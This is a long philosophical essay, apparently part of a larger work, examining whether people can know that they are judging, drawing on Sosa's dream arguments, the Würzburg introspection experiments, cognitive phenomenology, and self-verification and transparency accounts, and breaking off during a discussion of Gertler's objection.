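If the model is right about judgments, it seems to yield a very short proof that one is not dreaming:

1. Nobody affirms anything while dreaming.
2. I am now affirming that I am awake.
3. So I am not dreaming.

To get from "not dreaming" to "awake" we must add that people affirm nothing in dreamless sleep, which hardly anyone would dispute.

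The argument answers one kind of scepticism about dreams quite well. On the orthodox view, the woman's belief that she sees rain seems too unsafe to be knowledge, because she could easily have been asleep and believed the same thing falsely. On the imagination model, she could still easily have been asleep, but she would then only have imagined believing that she saw rain, so she would not have had a false belief about it.

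Hamdo reports that Sosa also makes a bolder claim, arguing that "I think, therefore I am awake" is as good as Descartes's cogito. When the woman asks herself whether she is awake, she can affirm it, deny it or suspend judgment. If she affirms it, she will be right, given the first premise. If she denies it, she will be wrong, because denying is also affirming something, and only people who are awake do that. If she suspends judgment, she avoids error but passes up an answer she knows in advance would be correct. The same is true when she asks whether she is thinking.

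If the imagination model is true, nobody can affirm either conclusion and be wrong. The cogito doesn't depend on that model. On the orthodox view, a sleeper can be mistaken when she affirms that she is awake, but not when she affirms that she exists. The conclusion that she is awake is therefore no more certain than the imagination model, which is disputed. Much of the evidence for and against the model comes from sleep laboratories and from people's reports after waking, and a sceptic who doubts that she is awake won't let her rely on either.

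### A thinner kind of thinking

Dreaming also seems to affect the claims "I think" and "I affirm" differently. Imagining is enough for the cogito, so Descartes can truly say that he thinks even if he is dreaming, but someone who is dreaming can't truly say that she affirms.

Sosa discusses this move. In a thin sense of "think", one thinks merely by having a thought before one's mind, and dreamers think in that sense. The thought that one is having a thought is then true whenever it occurs, whether one is asleep or awake. The affirmation that one is affirming something is also true whenever it occurs, but one can dream of affirming something without actually affirming it, which isn't possible with thinking in the thin sense.

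He argues that this doesn't rescue the cogito. Knowing something requires taking it to be true, and a person may have a thin thought without affirming it. A dreamer who has the thin thought "I am thinking" has a true thought, but she doesn't know that it is true. If she affirms it, she meets this requirement for knowledge, but affirming is the kind of thinking that she might only be dreaming she is doing.

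This result is awkward for the Cartesian tradition. Descartes supposed that even if he was only dreaming of a fire, he could be certain that he seemed to see one. Sosa says that on his model, traditional scepticism, including Descartes's, isn't radical enough. If the woman may be dreaming, we can doubt not only whether it is raining but also whether she thinks it is.

One could reply that if she is really *asking* whether she thinks it is raining, she can't merely be dreaming the answer, since a question and its answer must either both be in the dream or both be in reality. Sosa grants that this may be so, but observes that by the same reasoning, if she is really asking whether she sees rain, she isn't merely dreaming that she sees it. So as far as dreams are concerned, her knowledge of her own judgment has no advantage over her knowledge of the weather.

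### What the dreamer cannot check

The obvious objection to the proof is that the woman could dream it. Asleep at her desk, she could dream that she considers whether dreamers affirm things, decides that they don't, notes that she is affirming that she is awake, and concludes that she is awake. Her second premise, that she is affirming something, would be false, and she would have no way to find that out. Hamdo quotes Claudia Lorena García's remark that a dream belief can look, taste and smell like a real one, but we can't conclude from this that it is real. In *Sosa’s Responses to Dreaming Skepticism* (2009), García argues that denying that dreams contain beliefs doesn't seem to defeat the sceptic.

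Ichikawa draws a similar conclusion, even though he accepts the imagination model. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that dreams still produce experiences that a person can't tell from waking ones, and that it would be "epistemically irresponsible" to believe that one is awake just because dreams contain no beliefs. The worry is now that what the woman takes for a belief about the rain might be a dreamt imagining, rather than a false belief.

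Sosa's answer resembles the disjunctivist's. Two states can be hard to tell apart even though only one justifies a person in thinking something. The woman is justified when she really thinks that she thinks, but when she only dreams that she does, there is no thought to justify.

The case of dreams can't decide between Sosa and Ichikawa. Sosa has shown that a waking thinker could not easily be wrong in believing that she is affirming something, because if she were dreaming she would not believe it. Ichikawa asks what entitles her to believe it when she is awake. If all she has to go on is how things seem, and they would seem the same in a dream, he is right that she is being careless. But if she can tell directly that she is affirming, as the access principle says, she has something to go on that no dreamer has. Ichikawa's objection therefore assumes that the principle is false, or at least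 that it doesn't help her here, while Sosa's proof needs something like it to be true.

Gregory, in *Imagining a Way Out of Dream Skepticism* (2024), proposes a test for being awake that avoids the question of whether one is judging. It relies on the claim that nobody can have two separate imagined experiences in the same sense, such as sight, at once. Someone can picture a forest while seeing her office, but not while separately picturing her office. So if dream experiences are imagined, the woman can look at the street, try to picture a forest as well, and, if she succeeds, conclude that she is really seeing the street. But one might dream of passing this test. Thomas Hobbes raised the same objection to Descartes's test for being awake, which was whether one's experience fits with the rest of one's life.

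### Dreamers who know that they are dreaming

Lucid dreams, in which the sleeper knows that she is dreaming, are also a problem for the proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes laboratory studies in which sleepers signaled that they had become lucid by moving their eyes right, left, right, left, as agreed beforehand, and others in which lucid dreamers responded to sounds that experimenters played. These people seem to have correctly judged, while dreaming, that they were dreaming. It is hard to believe that they only imagined knowing it. If they did judge it, the first premise is false as it stands.

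A defender of the model can say that such a judgment occurs during the dream without being part of it, just as someone may hear her alarm clock for a moment while a dream about something else continues. This reply protects the claim that dreams consist of imaginings, but it doesn't help the proof, which requires that people affirm nothing while they dream.

A better repair is to restrict the model to non-lucid dreams, as Matthew Soteriou and others do. The proof can still work with this restriction. If nobody affirms anything in a non-lucid dream, then anyone who affirms that she is awake is either awake or dreaming lucidly. A lucid dreamer knows that she isn't awake, so she doesn't affirm that she is.

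But once we allow that lucid dreams can contain real judgments, it is harder to deny that other dreams can too. In one published report, a man dreams that he is standing on a mountain and notices that the sun is too high for autumn. He works out that, unless he is dreaming, his shadow should be about as long as he is tall. He sees that it is only about 30 centimetres long and accepts that the landscape is an illusion. If he came to know by inference that he was dreaming, he presumably judged some of the premises while the dream was not yet lucid. The imagination theorist can answer that people sometimes learn things by imagining, such as whether a table will fit through a hallway, so imagined steps could have led him to real knowledge. That may be right about this dreamer, but there are also false awakenings, in which a sleeper dreams of waking up in her own bedroom and seems to conclude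 that she is awake. If even one such sleeper really draws that conclusion, the repaired proof fails too.

### Deception without false belief

Hamdo thinks the debate about whether dreams contain beliefs misses what worried Descartes. He grants for the sake of argument that dreamers form no beliefs, but argues that dreams still reproduce what he calls the phenomenology of believing, the feeling of taking a scene to be real. Dream images appear involuntarily and the dreamer can't dismiss them, so she feels as though she were endorsing what she sees. He concludes that experience can deceive a person who holds no false belief, and that scepticism about dreams survives as a doubt about whether we can trust our own point of view.

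Hamdo compares dreaming to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which one of two equal lines looks longer even to someone who has measured them. This supports his view by showing that an appearance can be misleading without a false belief. But someone who has measured the lines is no longer deceived by them. If the dreamer is deceived, she must be going along with the appearance, which is very close to judging that it is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a suggestion that would help Hamdo, that merely taking something for granted might be enough for deception. The dreamer would then take it for granted that she was at her window without judging that she was. This describes many dreams fairly well, but it also describes much of waking life.

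Hamdo's claim that the feeling is the same also needs more support than he gives it. He relies on Descartes's descriptions and on familiar examples of vivid dreams, all of which come from people who were awake when they compared dreaming with waking. Soteriou suggests that the two may differ because a dreamer represents a point of view on the objects in her dream but doesn't occupy it as a waking person occupies hers. Even if that is true, only someone awake might be able to appreciate the difference.

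### What dreams imply for access

Suppose Sosa's model is correct and the woman, asleep at her desk, judges nothing. She can't tell that she judges nothing, but this, like dreamless sleep, is not a counterexample to the access principle. Her failure in the dream doesn't rule out her recognising her judgment at the real window the next morning, but it isn't evidence that she can.

If the model covers all her dream beliefs, it covers her beliefs about herself, so she only imagined taking herself to be judging that it was raining. The dream then doesn't refute infallibility, because she had no false belief about whether she was judging. It refutes infallibility only on a mixed view, on which she imagines concluding that it is raining but really believes that she has concluded it.

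The orthodox view is more troublesome for the access principle. If sleepers really judge that lions are chasing them, then people make a great many judgments each night while unable to reflect on anything. A defender of the principle can treat these sleepers like the injured athlete who is too busy with the match to notice his pain. That comparison is plausible for someone who would notice her judgment if she stopped to consider it, but less plausible for a sleeper so confused that trying to consider it would only lead to more dreaming.

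## Whether anything in experience marks an act as judging

Hamdo's argument about dreams assumes that taking a scene to be real has a feeling of its own. If judging feels different from wondering, hoping and imagining, a person might be able to tell from the feeling that she is judging. Psychologists looked for such a feeling in the laboratory more than a century ago.

### The Würzburg experiments

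Scholars around 1900 disagreed widely about what happens in the mind when someone judges. Wilhelm Wundt, for example, thought that judging divides a whole thought into its parts, while Christoph Sigwart thought it joins separate ideas together. In *Experimentell psychologische Untersuchungen über das Urteil*, Marbe (1901) blamed the disagreement on their method, since each had relied on what he noticed in himself. Marbe, who taught philosophy at Würzburg, instead gave tasks to other people and varied the conditions.

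He counted as a judgment any conscious event that one can sensibly call right or wrong. On this definition a spoken sentence can be a judgment, but so can pointing towards one's house or singing a note to match another. Two professors, Külpe and Roetteken, did the tasks in separate sessions, and after each task they immediately described what had gone through their minds. (Marbe thought that attending to an inner event while it is happening changes it or even stops it.) They compared weights and shades of grey, answered questions aloud, silently and by gesture, and translated Latin sentences from Spinoza's *Ethics*. A few of their reports show how much the results varied:

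| Task | Külpe's report | Roetteken's report |
|---|---|---|
| Lift weights of 70 g and 105 g, then turn over the heavier | A flash of doubt during the second lift | The words "heavy" and "equal", then doubt and a mental picture of a question mark |
| Sing or whistle the note of a tuning fork | Nothing besides the singing | Tension and imagined notes, then a "consciousness of correctness" |
| Answer 12 + 13 silently | A clear "25", with sensations in the lips | Effort, then "27", with uncertainty |
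| Silently name the capital of France | "Paris" | "Paris", with certainty |
| Silently name the author of *The Maid of Orleans* | "Schiller", automatically | "Schiller", automatically and without the certainty |
| Translate "Homo cogitat" aloud | Nothing besides the translation | Nothing besides the translation |

If some conscious feature turned these events into judgments, it should have appeared every time. In many trials, Külpe and Roetteken noticed nothing besides the answer itself. In the others, they noticed a word, a picture, a bodily tension or a doubt, but no single feature kept recurring. Both men were astonished at how little they had found. Marbe concluded that no conscious feature makes an experience a judgment.

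Lindworsky, in *Judgment Assumption Question*, argues that the definition was far too broad, which made this result inevitable. He also thinks Marbe's observers lacked the training for such difficult introspection. According to him, Messer's *Experimentell-psychologische Untersuchungen über das Denken*, a later study from the same laboratory, found that judging had an active character and felt different both from a string of words produced by mere association and from attaching a description to a thing (as in "the wet street").

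The complaint about the definition is only partly fair. It would be no surprise if singing a note and doing a sum had nothing in common. But Marbe also had his observers answer in complete sentences, which anyone would count as judgments, and he found no common feature in those answers either.

A more serious problem is that Marbe looked for something that *accompanied* the answer. If judging that Paris is the capital of France feels a certain way, the feeling may belong to the judging itself, and Külpe might not have thought to list it as a separate event. To find it, Marbe would have needed a comparison, such as asking Külpe to run the word "Paris" through his head as part of a song and then say whether answering the question had felt any different. Many of the questions were also so easy that the observer could recall the answer without having to settle anything. The experiments therefore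 count against a separate signal that accompanies every judgment, but they don't show that judging a claim feels the same as entertaining it.

Some of the reports mention doubt, certainty or effort that came without words or pictures. When Külpe divided 51 by 17, he could describe his experience only as noticing that the division came out even. Marbe called such experiences *Bewusstseinslagen*, roughly "states of consciousness". Observers were sure they had them but could hardly describe them.

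The Würzburg psychologists came to believe that people can think without images, which started a long dispute. Edward Titchener, at Cornell University, answered that well-trained observers found faint images or bodily sensations in such cases. Wundt objected to the method itself. Each side could say the other's observers had overlooked or imagined something, and nobody could check independently. The dispute had limited bearing on judging. Roetteken felt certain about "Paris" and not about "Schiller", but he presumably judged both answers to be right, so the feeling of certainty can't be what made them judgments.

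### From knowing a thought to feeling it

Some philosophers argue that thoughts must have a feeling of their own, whatever observers report, because we could not otherwise know them as we do. Kriegel, in *The Character of Cognitive Phenomenology*, attributes the argument to Alvin Goldman and David Pitt. A state's felt character is what it is like to be in that state. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

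1. We can identify our conscious thoughts immediately, by introspection and without inference.
2. We could not do this if our conscious thoughts had no distinctive felt character.
3. So our conscious thoughts have a distinctive felt character.

This feeling is supposed to be something beyond any words or pictures that come with the thought. Kriegel gives the example of two people listening to the news in French, only one of whom speaks the language. They hear the same sounds, but their experiences differ, and he thinks the best explanation is that the French speaker has an experience of understanding.

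Carruthers thinks we infer what we are thinking from words, images and circumstances, so he rejects the first premise. If he is right, the argument gives no reason to think thoughts have a feeling of their own. But he still has to answer Boghossian's regress argument and explain how the inference can be so quick that nobody notices making it.

One can also accept that we know our thoughts immediately but deny that we recognise them by their feel. A woman asked her name gives it at once, without picking it out from other names by what it is like to think of it. Marbe's theory of judging suggests how this could work. He held that an experience is a judgment because the person means it, or what it stands for, to agree with something else, and that this aim need not be conscious. He compared this to a painter who makes a patch of skin too dark so that he can later go over it in a lighter colour.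 If told it is too dark, the painter can answer that he did it on purpose, even though he didn't have that purpose in mind while painting.

If judging is similar, the woman at the window might be able to say at once that she was settling whether it was raining, without any feeling to go by. But this does not explain how she knows it. Nichols and Stich's monitoring mechanism might explain it, but Goldman objected that such a mechanism could not detect which attitude a person is taking. If judging had a felt character, the mechanism would have something to detect, which is a good reason to take the second premise seriously.

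If both premises are true, then thoughts have a distinctive feeling, but this feeling could go with their *contents*. Thinking about rain might feel different from thinking about snow, and the woman could use this difference to tell that her thought was about rain. But the difference would be there whether she judged that it was raining or only entertained the idea, so she would still not know whether she had concluded anything.

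To conclude that judging has a distinctive feeling, we would need a stronger premise, that we can tell immediately whether we are judging something or only entertaining it. For clear cases, this is almost the access principle itself. A defender of the principle therefore can't use the argument to support it, because the argument assumes access in order to show that judging has a feeling. An opponent could even use the second premise against her. If we can't know a state immediately unless it has a distinctive feeling, and judging has none, then we can't know immediately that we are judging.

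### A feeling of taking a stand

Kriegel thinks judging has a distinctive feeling, which he calls a "credal feeling", a term from the philosopher L. J. Cohen. It is the feeling of committing oneself on whether something is true. He says everyone knows this feeling from the difference between judging something and merely entertaining it, and without this difference we could not tell by introspection which of the two we were doing.

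He argues that the feeling must belong to the attitude, since someone can judge and entertain exactly the same content. At the beginning of *Father Goriot*, Balzac assures his readers that everything in the story is true. The assurance is part of the novel, so it can't make the book nonfiction. In the same way, adding "and this is true" to a thought one is only entertaining doesn't turn it into a judgment.

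Kriegel doesn't think that the feeling can be broken down into simpler parts, so he describes it with twenty-three statements about what judging is like. The judgment feels as if the evidence compels it, for instance, and one can't make it at will. Suspecting that it is raining feels like being inclined to judge that it is. Judging also feels final, even when one isn't fully confident. This last feature might help the woman distinguish a hesitant judgment from a guess, since someone who guesses "rain" when a friend presses her doesn't feel that she has settled the question.

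However, the list describes a judgment made after weighing the evidence. Kriegel distinguishes this from a thought that simply occurs to a person, such as suddenly realising that she hasn't paid the phone bill. Many everyday judgments are more like that realisation. The woman who looks out of the window and sees umbrellas need not feel that she has met her obligations as an inquirer, another item on the list. The access principle also covers her judgment, so a feeling that comes only with deliberation would not be enough.

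Kriegel also holds that a conscious act is a judgment if and only if it presents its content as true in this felt way. Hamdo's dreamers, who feel as though they were endorsing what they see, would then be judging. Someone who agrees with Sosa that these dreamers judge nothing must either deny that they have the feeling or allow that a person can have it without judging. In the second case, judging would not consist in having the feeling, though the feeling might still be good evidence that a waking person is judging.

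### Thinking without words or pictures

Kriegel relies mostly on what readers will recognise in themselves. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt developed a more systematic way of collecting reports. His participants wear a beeper that goes off at unpredictable moments during the day, so they have little chance to prepare an experience to report. At each beep, they note what they were experiencing just before it, and an interviewer later helps them describe it.

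Some participants report what Hurlburt calls "unsymbolised thinking". They say that when the beep sounded, they were thinking something definite, but not in words, pictures or any other symbols. For example, a woman might say she was thinking that her tax form would be late, although she was not saying this to herself or picturing the form.

Such reports are a problem for Carruthers. His theory predicts that people won't attribute a thought to themselves without some sensory cue, such as a phrase in inner speech or a mental picture (Rimkevičius 2020, *The Interpretive-Sensory Access Theory of Self-Knowledge*). If the woman had no cue, it is hard to see what she could have inferred her thought from.

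Carruthers replies that the cues were there but the participants failed to report them. A phrase may have gone through the woman's head a second before the moment she had to describe, or a second after it. She may also have forgotten it, since such phrases are often brief and fragmentary, and a loud noise can interfere with memory of what came just before. He adds that the reports are inconsistent. Some people never report unsymbolised thinking, some report it only rarely, and others report it and later take it back.

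The reply shows that a person could lose track of a cue, but not that she had one. The inconsistency is also weak evidence, since people may differ in how they think. On the other hand, a person could report that there were no words because she forgot them within a few seconds. Titchener and the Würzburg psychologists had the same argument about reports collected in the laboratory rather than with a beeper.

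Georges Rey suggested studying people in meditation, who have very little around them from which to infer their own thoughts. Rimkevičius reasons that if people are aware of their thoughts without sensory cues, they should report this more often in such conditions. When Hurlburt and colleagues sampled the experiences of people resting in a brain scanner in a pilot study, the participants reported no fewer sensory cues than usual. An experienced meditator in an earlier study reported more sensory experiences than most people do. Rimkevičius warns that both samples were very small. Lying still also does not stop people from picturing things or talking to themselves, so these studies hardly tested what people can know without sensory cues.

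If unsymbolised thinking is real, a person can know what she is thinking without words or pictures, but this doesn't settle how she recognises her judgments. She might judge that her tax form will be late, or worry that it will be. Both thoughts could occur without words or pictures, so she would need some other way to tell them apart.

### How far to trust such reports

All of this evidence depends on what people say about their own experience, and Schwitzgebel doubts that they are good at describing it. Bayne's *Introspective Insecurity* quotes him as writing that "most people are poor introspectors of their own ongoing conscious experience". He thinks people make serious mistakes about even its most basic features, including when they are calm and reflecting carefully.

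In one example, Schwitzgebel asks people to picture the front of their house. Many can't say how much of it they picture clearly at once, or whether the edges of the image have any colour before they think about colour. In another, people look straight ahead while slowly moving a playing card in from the side. They are surprised at how close to the centre it must come before they can tell a jack from a queen, because they tend to believe that they see a wide area in sharp detail. He also points out that philosophers who have considered the question for years disagree about whether thinking has any feeling beyond words and images, so at least one side seems to be badly wrong about its own experience.

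Bayne replies that difficult cases give us no reason to distrust introspection in easy ones, and Schwitzgebel admits that there are easy ones. Even the card test depends on trusting some introspective reports, since we learn that people were wrong about their vision in general by believing them when they say, during the test, that they can't see the card clearly. Bayne suggests that the dispute about thought may be largely verbal, because the two sides may mean different things by "phenomenal consciousness", the philosophers' term for what experience is like.

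Bayne's defence of introspection is reasonable in general, but it gives little support to the claim that we can feel ourselves judging. He defends our knowledge of states that there is something it is like to be in, so his defence covers judging only if judging is such a state. The Würzburg psychologists and their successors disagree about whether it is. If their disagreement is verbal, Kriegel's "credal feeling" may be little more than a name for the fact that we can usually tell when we have made up our minds.

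Bayne also distinguishes between using introspection to pick out an experience from the others one is having and using it to classify that experience correctly. He compares picking out an experience without classifying it to following something in the sky with one's eyes without recognising it as a bird. He mainly defends the more modest claim that we can usually pick out our experiences. But to know that she is judging, the woman needs to classify what she is doing. She might be fully aware of her thought about the rain without knowing whether it is a judgment or a strong suspicion.

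### Catching a judgment in the act

Even if judging has a feeling of its own, a judgment may end too quickly for anyone to notice herself making it. Matthew Soteriou argued in 2005 that nobody can consciously and truly judge that she is now judging something. Dohrn discusses his arguments in *Can't one truly judge that one is judging?*

Soteriou doesn't conclude that our judgments are hidden from us. He holds that whenever someone consciously judges that it is raining, she also has a standing belief that she is judging this, and that the belief can't be false. So he accepts something close to both the access principle and infallibility. His point is that her awareness of judging is not a further judgment. (The claim that she always has this belief seems too strong. It is hard to see how Dretske's Suzy, who doesn't yet understand what judging is, could believe that she is doing it.)

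One of Soteriou's arguments appeals to a regress. Suppose the woman could consciously judge that it is raining only by also consciously judging that she was judging this. That second judgment would require a third about it, and so on without end. Soteriou infers that her awareness of judging must be a standing belief.

Dohrn answers that this doesn't follow. The regress shows that a conscious judgment doesn't always require another judgment about it, but it doesn't rule one out. The woman might judge that it is raining, judge that she is judging this, and stop there. Only the last judgment in the series would need some other kind of awareness, which could be the standing belief that Soteriou describes.

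Soteriou's other argument is that a judgment about one's judging replaces the judgment it is about. "It is raining" and "I am judging that it is raining" are different propositions, so when the woman consciously judges that she is judging that it is raining, she is no longer judging that it is raining, and what she judges is false. Being quick doesn't help, because a judgment doesn't last as a sensation does. To be true, the second judgment would have to occur at the same time as the first.

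Dohrn points out that this assumes nobody can make two judgments at once, and he sees no good reason to accept that assumption. People can surely judge at the same moment that it is raining and that the street is wet. Even if two separate acts can't occur together, the woman could make one judgment with both contents, "It is raining, and I am judging that it is raining." She judges that it is raining by making this judgment, so its second half is true. Soteriou might object that this act differs from simply judging that she is judging. Dohrn accepts this, but it is still an act *by which* she judges that she is judging.

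He also invites readers to judge attentively that they are reading his article and, at the same time, that they are judging this, and he is confident that they will succeed. The experiment is less convincing than the argument, because someone who switches quickly between two thoughts might easily believe that she had them together, and she could check only by the kind of introspection that Schwitzgebel distrusts. Dohrn's appeal to ordinary speech is better. If someone asks the woman whether she really thinks it is raining and she answers "Yes, I think it's raining", she seems to be attending to her own view as well as to the weather.

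Even if Soteriou were right, the access principle could still be true. The woman could judge a moment later that she had *just* judged that it was raining, much as Külpe and Roetteken described their answers as soon as they had given them. The principle already has to allow for such a delay.

The second half of Dohrn's combined judgment can't be false, as long as judging two things together includes judging each of them. But the woman can also entertain both halves without judging either. The words "it is raining, and I am judging that it is raining" might run through her head on a dry day as she rehearses a part in a play. The mention of judging would then be part of her lines, as Balzac's assurance that his story is true is part of the story.

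## Knowing that one judges by judging

Several philosophers hope to explain self-knowledge by the fact that some judgments about oneself, like the second half of Dohrn's combined judgment, can't be false. On their accounts, the woman at the window can know that she judges that it is raining just by judging it, without having a special feeling or observing her own mind.

### Judgments that make themselves true

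Tyler Burge proposed the best-known account of this kind in 1988. He begins with Descartes's "I am now thinking" and adds a content, as in "I think (with this very thought) that writing requires concentration". The lecture notes *Burge on ‘basic self-knowledge’* (2004) quote his claim that such judgments are self-verifying. Burge also claims that they are knowledge and that they explain more of our self-knowledge than people usually suppose.

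He thinks the words "with this very thought" tie the judgment to what it is about. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Status of Self-Verifying Judgments*, T. Parent objects that these words tie the judgment only to itself, and not to the thought that writing requires concentration. Parent's simpler explanation is that the judgment contains the thought it is about, just as the sentence "I am thinking that it is raining" contains "it is raining". Whoever makes the judgment therefore has the thought she says she has.

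But Parent uses "thinking" broadly, to cover any attitude towards a content, so the contained thought need not be a judgment. On a dry morning, the woman can correctly judge "I am thinking that it is raining" because she has the thought of rain in mind, even though she knows it is dry. Her judgment guarantees that she is thinking this content, but not which attitude she takes towards it.

A reviewer of Parent's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews disputes even the guarantee about content. Someone who believes that John believes that Jane smokes has a belief that contains the thought that Jane smokes, but she may not believe it, hope for it or doubt it herself. Dretske would agree that having a belief that contains a content does not show that one thinks that content. Parent can answer that the person at least entertains the thought, but the reviewer doubts that entertaining a thought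 is a way of taking an attitude towards it.

A judgment that can't be false may also fall short of knowledge. Suppose someone secretly moves Oscar from Earth to Twin Earth and leaves him there so long that his "water" thoughts come to be about the other liquid. Whenever he judges "I am thinking that water is wet", he is right, but he can't tell whether his thought is about water or the other liquid. Anthony Brueckner argued that Oscar therefore doesn't know what he is thinking. Burge replies that a person can know something by sight without knowing that the conditions for seeing it are met, and he thinks self-knowledge is no more demanding. He adds that people are entitled to their judgments about their own thoughts because they could not examine their reasons critically without knowing what those thoughts were. The encyclopedia reports the objection that such judgments may be fit for use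 in critical reasoning only because people are already entitled to them.

An agent that made no judgments would make none of the judgments Burge describes, so it would never make a false one. But if it could entertain thoughts, it might entertain the thought "I am thinking that it is raining", which would be true. So a thought can be self-verifying even if the agent thinking it makes no judgments.

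### From thinking to judging

If we replace "think" with "judge", the guarantee disappears. The farmer who longs for rain judges that she is judging that it is raining, but she is only hoping that it is. Her judgment about herself contains the thought of rain, but this doesn't make her judge that it is raining.

The lecture notes follow Boghossian in limiting Burge's account to present thoughts and present judgments, because judging that one has a certain standing belief, that one is afraid, or that one had a thought yesterday does not make it so. The farmer's mistake suggests that even this scope is too broad, unless judgments about judging have some special form.

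Parent looks for such a form. He first considers "I judge, hereby, that it is raining", where "hereby" is meant to refer to the act of judging that it is raining. He admits that this isn't enough, because if the farmer uses these words and there is no such act, "hereby" refers to nothing and she is wrong.

He therefore suggests that an act of judging could serve as its own name. He calls this "Lagadonian" reference, after the scholars of Lagado in *Gulliver's Travels*, who hold things up instead of using words. Someone who can mention an umbrella only by holding it up can't mention an umbrella that isn't there. Similarly, if the woman refers to her judgment that it is raining by using that judgment itself, she can't say that she is making it unless she is.

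Parent calls this speculative, and the reviewer finds little independent evidence that thoughts ever work in this way. Even if they do, the guarantee covers only cases in which a person really does hold up a judgment. The farmer holds up a hope and calls it a judgment, so Parent can say that she has not made an infallible self-attribution, but the farmer can't tell that she hasn't. Similarly, anyone who holds up an umbrella and calls it an umbrella is right, but this doesn't help people who can't tell umbrellas from parasols.

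Parent accepts that a person should plausibly be able to tell judging something from hoping, doubting or denying it before she counts as knowing that she judges it, and that his infallible attributions don't show how she could. One suggestion, which the encyclopedia attributes partly to Parent, is that a self-verifying judgment counts as knowledge if the person is aware, while making it, that it verifies itself. For "I judge that it is raining", she would have to be aware that her attribution includes a judgment and not a hope, which is what she needed to find out.

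An agent that made no judgments could never make the kind of attribution Parent describes. It would not find this out by trying, because it could produce a hope or a string of words instead of a judgment.

### Looking at the weather

When the woman uses the transparency method, she looks at the weather to find out what she believes. Evans claimed that anyone who does this necessarily gains knowledge of her own mind, and that even a determined sceptic can't find "a gap in which to insert his knife".

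There does seem to be a gap, because drops and umbrellas are evidence about the weather and not about her. Neta's *The Puzzle of Transparency* quotes Richard Moran, who asks what right he has to answer a question about his belief by considering the reasons for expecting rain, since his belief "is quite a different subject-matter". He answers that he has this right if he may assume that the conclusion he draws from those reasons determines what he believes.

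Neta objects that this assumption may be empty. Concluding from the drops that it is raining surely involves believing that it is raining, so anyone who understands what concluding is may assume that she believes her conclusions, whether or not reflection usually shapes her beliefs. But then the assumption helps the woman only if she can tell that she has reached a conclusion. She can't use it if she has merely guessed that it is raining, and it doesn't help her recognise that she has guessed.

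Alex Byrne proposes instead that she infers "I believe that it is raining" from "It is raining." This is a bad argument by ordinary standards, since most rain falls without her believing anything about it. But inferring something from a premise requires believing the premise, so anyone who makes this inference reaches a true conclusion. The conclusion is true even when the premise is false, as when she mistook the sprinkler's drops for rain.

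Antonia Peacocke, in *Embedded Mental Action in Self-Attribution of Belief*, collects reasons to doubt that a woman who moves from "it is raining" to "I believe that it is raining" is making an inference. Inferences usually work for other people and other times, but the woman can't conclude from yesterday's rain that she believed yesterday that it was raining, or from today's rain that her neighbour believes it is raining. A conclusion is usually no better supported than its premises, but poor grounds for thinking that it is raining don't make it any less clear that she thinks so. People can also usually reason from a supposition, so if she supposes that it is raining, she can infer that the street is wet, but it would be absurd to infer that she believes it is raining.

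Neta adds that Byrne's proposal doesn't extend to the question of *why* someone believes something. People often answer this question too by looking at the world. Asked why they believe that it will rain, they may say that the barometer is falling. But they can't safely infer "I believe that it will rain because the barometer is falling" from "the falling barometer indicates rain", because they may have stronger evidence that it will stay dry, and so not believe that it will rain.

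The failure with suppositions matters most for knowing that one is judging. Byrne's inference is reliable because its premise is something the woman believes. If she were only supposing that it was raining, she could go through the same two sentences and say something false about herself. The method therefore works only if she applies it to the right kind of thought, and she can't use it to find out which kind she has. In an agent that made no judgments, "I believe that it is raining" might follow "It is raining" as one line of a song follows another, without any inference.

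### A fallible guide

In *Introspection and Inference*, Silins disagrees with Byrne's view that the transparency method depends on an inference. He says that when the woman consciously judges that it is raining, the judgment itself gives her justification to believe that she believes it. She needs no further information about herself. By contrast, I can find out whether you believe your trousers are on fire by checking whether they are, but only because I know that people notice such things.

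Silins doesn't even require a person to accept that she makes judgments. He imagines people who accept that there are beliefs but deny that there are judgments. They would still make judgments, and these would still put them in a good position to say what they believed.

Silins supports his view with Moore's paradox. "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining" could easily be true, but it would normally be irrational for someone to judge it to be true. He explains this by saying that judging that it is raining gives her a reason to reject the claim that she doesn't believe it.

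This reason can mislead her. Silins describes judging that a flight leaves at 1:20 and then realising that he does not believe this and did not believe it before. So there is a place for the sceptic's knife after all, since the woman may have judged that it is raining without believing it. Silins considers the objection that his view makes this possibility too easy to dismiss. She could reason as follows:

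1. I believe that it is raining.
2. If I believe that it is raining, I have not just judged it without believing it.
3. So I have not just judged it without believing it.

(Silins's own version also excludes the case in which the belief is about to form.) If her judgment is enough to justify the first line, she seems able to use that judgment to show that it isn't misleading. This would be like deciding that a witness is telling the truth because of his own testimony.

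Silins agrees that the reasoning fails, but he doesn't think this counts against his view. Evidence for a claim need not be evidence for everything that follows from it. Learning that Jones has a hairless pet makes it more likely that he has a hairless cat, but it may make it less likely that he has a cat.

The woman's judgment works similarly. The sceptic's hypothesis, that she is judging without believing, entails that she is judging, so it becomes slightly more likely when she judges. To use invented numbers, suppose that before she looks out, there is a 50% chance that she will judge that it is raining, and a 1% chance that she will judge it without believing it. Once she has judged it, the chance that she did so without believing it is 1 in 50, or 2%, and the chance that she believes it is 98%. Her judgment is very good evidence for the first line and slight evidence against the third.

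The calculation doesn't explain how she can dismiss the sceptic. Silins leaves that question open, though he is inclined to think that people may assume such hypotheses are false until they have a significant reason to take them seriously.

This is a convincing defence of judgment as a guide to *belief*. The access principle, however, is about knowing the judgment itself, and one might try to extend his view to cover that. If the woman's judgment can justify her in thinking that she believes it is raining, perhaps it can also justify her in thinking that she is judging that it is raining. It would even be a better guide to judging than to belief, since she can't make the judgment without judging. The no-judgment hypothesis also rules out her judgment, whereas the hypothesis about the flight predicts it. So if her evidence is the judgment itself, the no-judgment hypothesis is certainly false.

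However, her evidence might be weaker than that. Silins considers the reply that he never really judged that the flight left at 1:20, and answers that a state that felt enough like judging would also give him fallible justification for thinking that he believed it. On the no-judgment hypothesis, the woman's apparent judgments could be states of this kind. If her only evidence is that she seems to judge, the hypothesis predicts that evidence, and his calculation then supports the sceptic. An agent with such states and no judgments might even be justified in thinking that it believed that it was raining, although it could never judge that it believed this.

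### Finding a view and making a new one

Brie Gertler objects that the transparency method can create the view it was supposed to discover. Suppose the woman, back at her tax form, still believes that it is raining. A friend asks whether she thinks so, and she looks out, sees that the rain has stopped, and says no. Her answer is right about what she thinks now, but it would be wrong as an answer about what she thought a moment ago.

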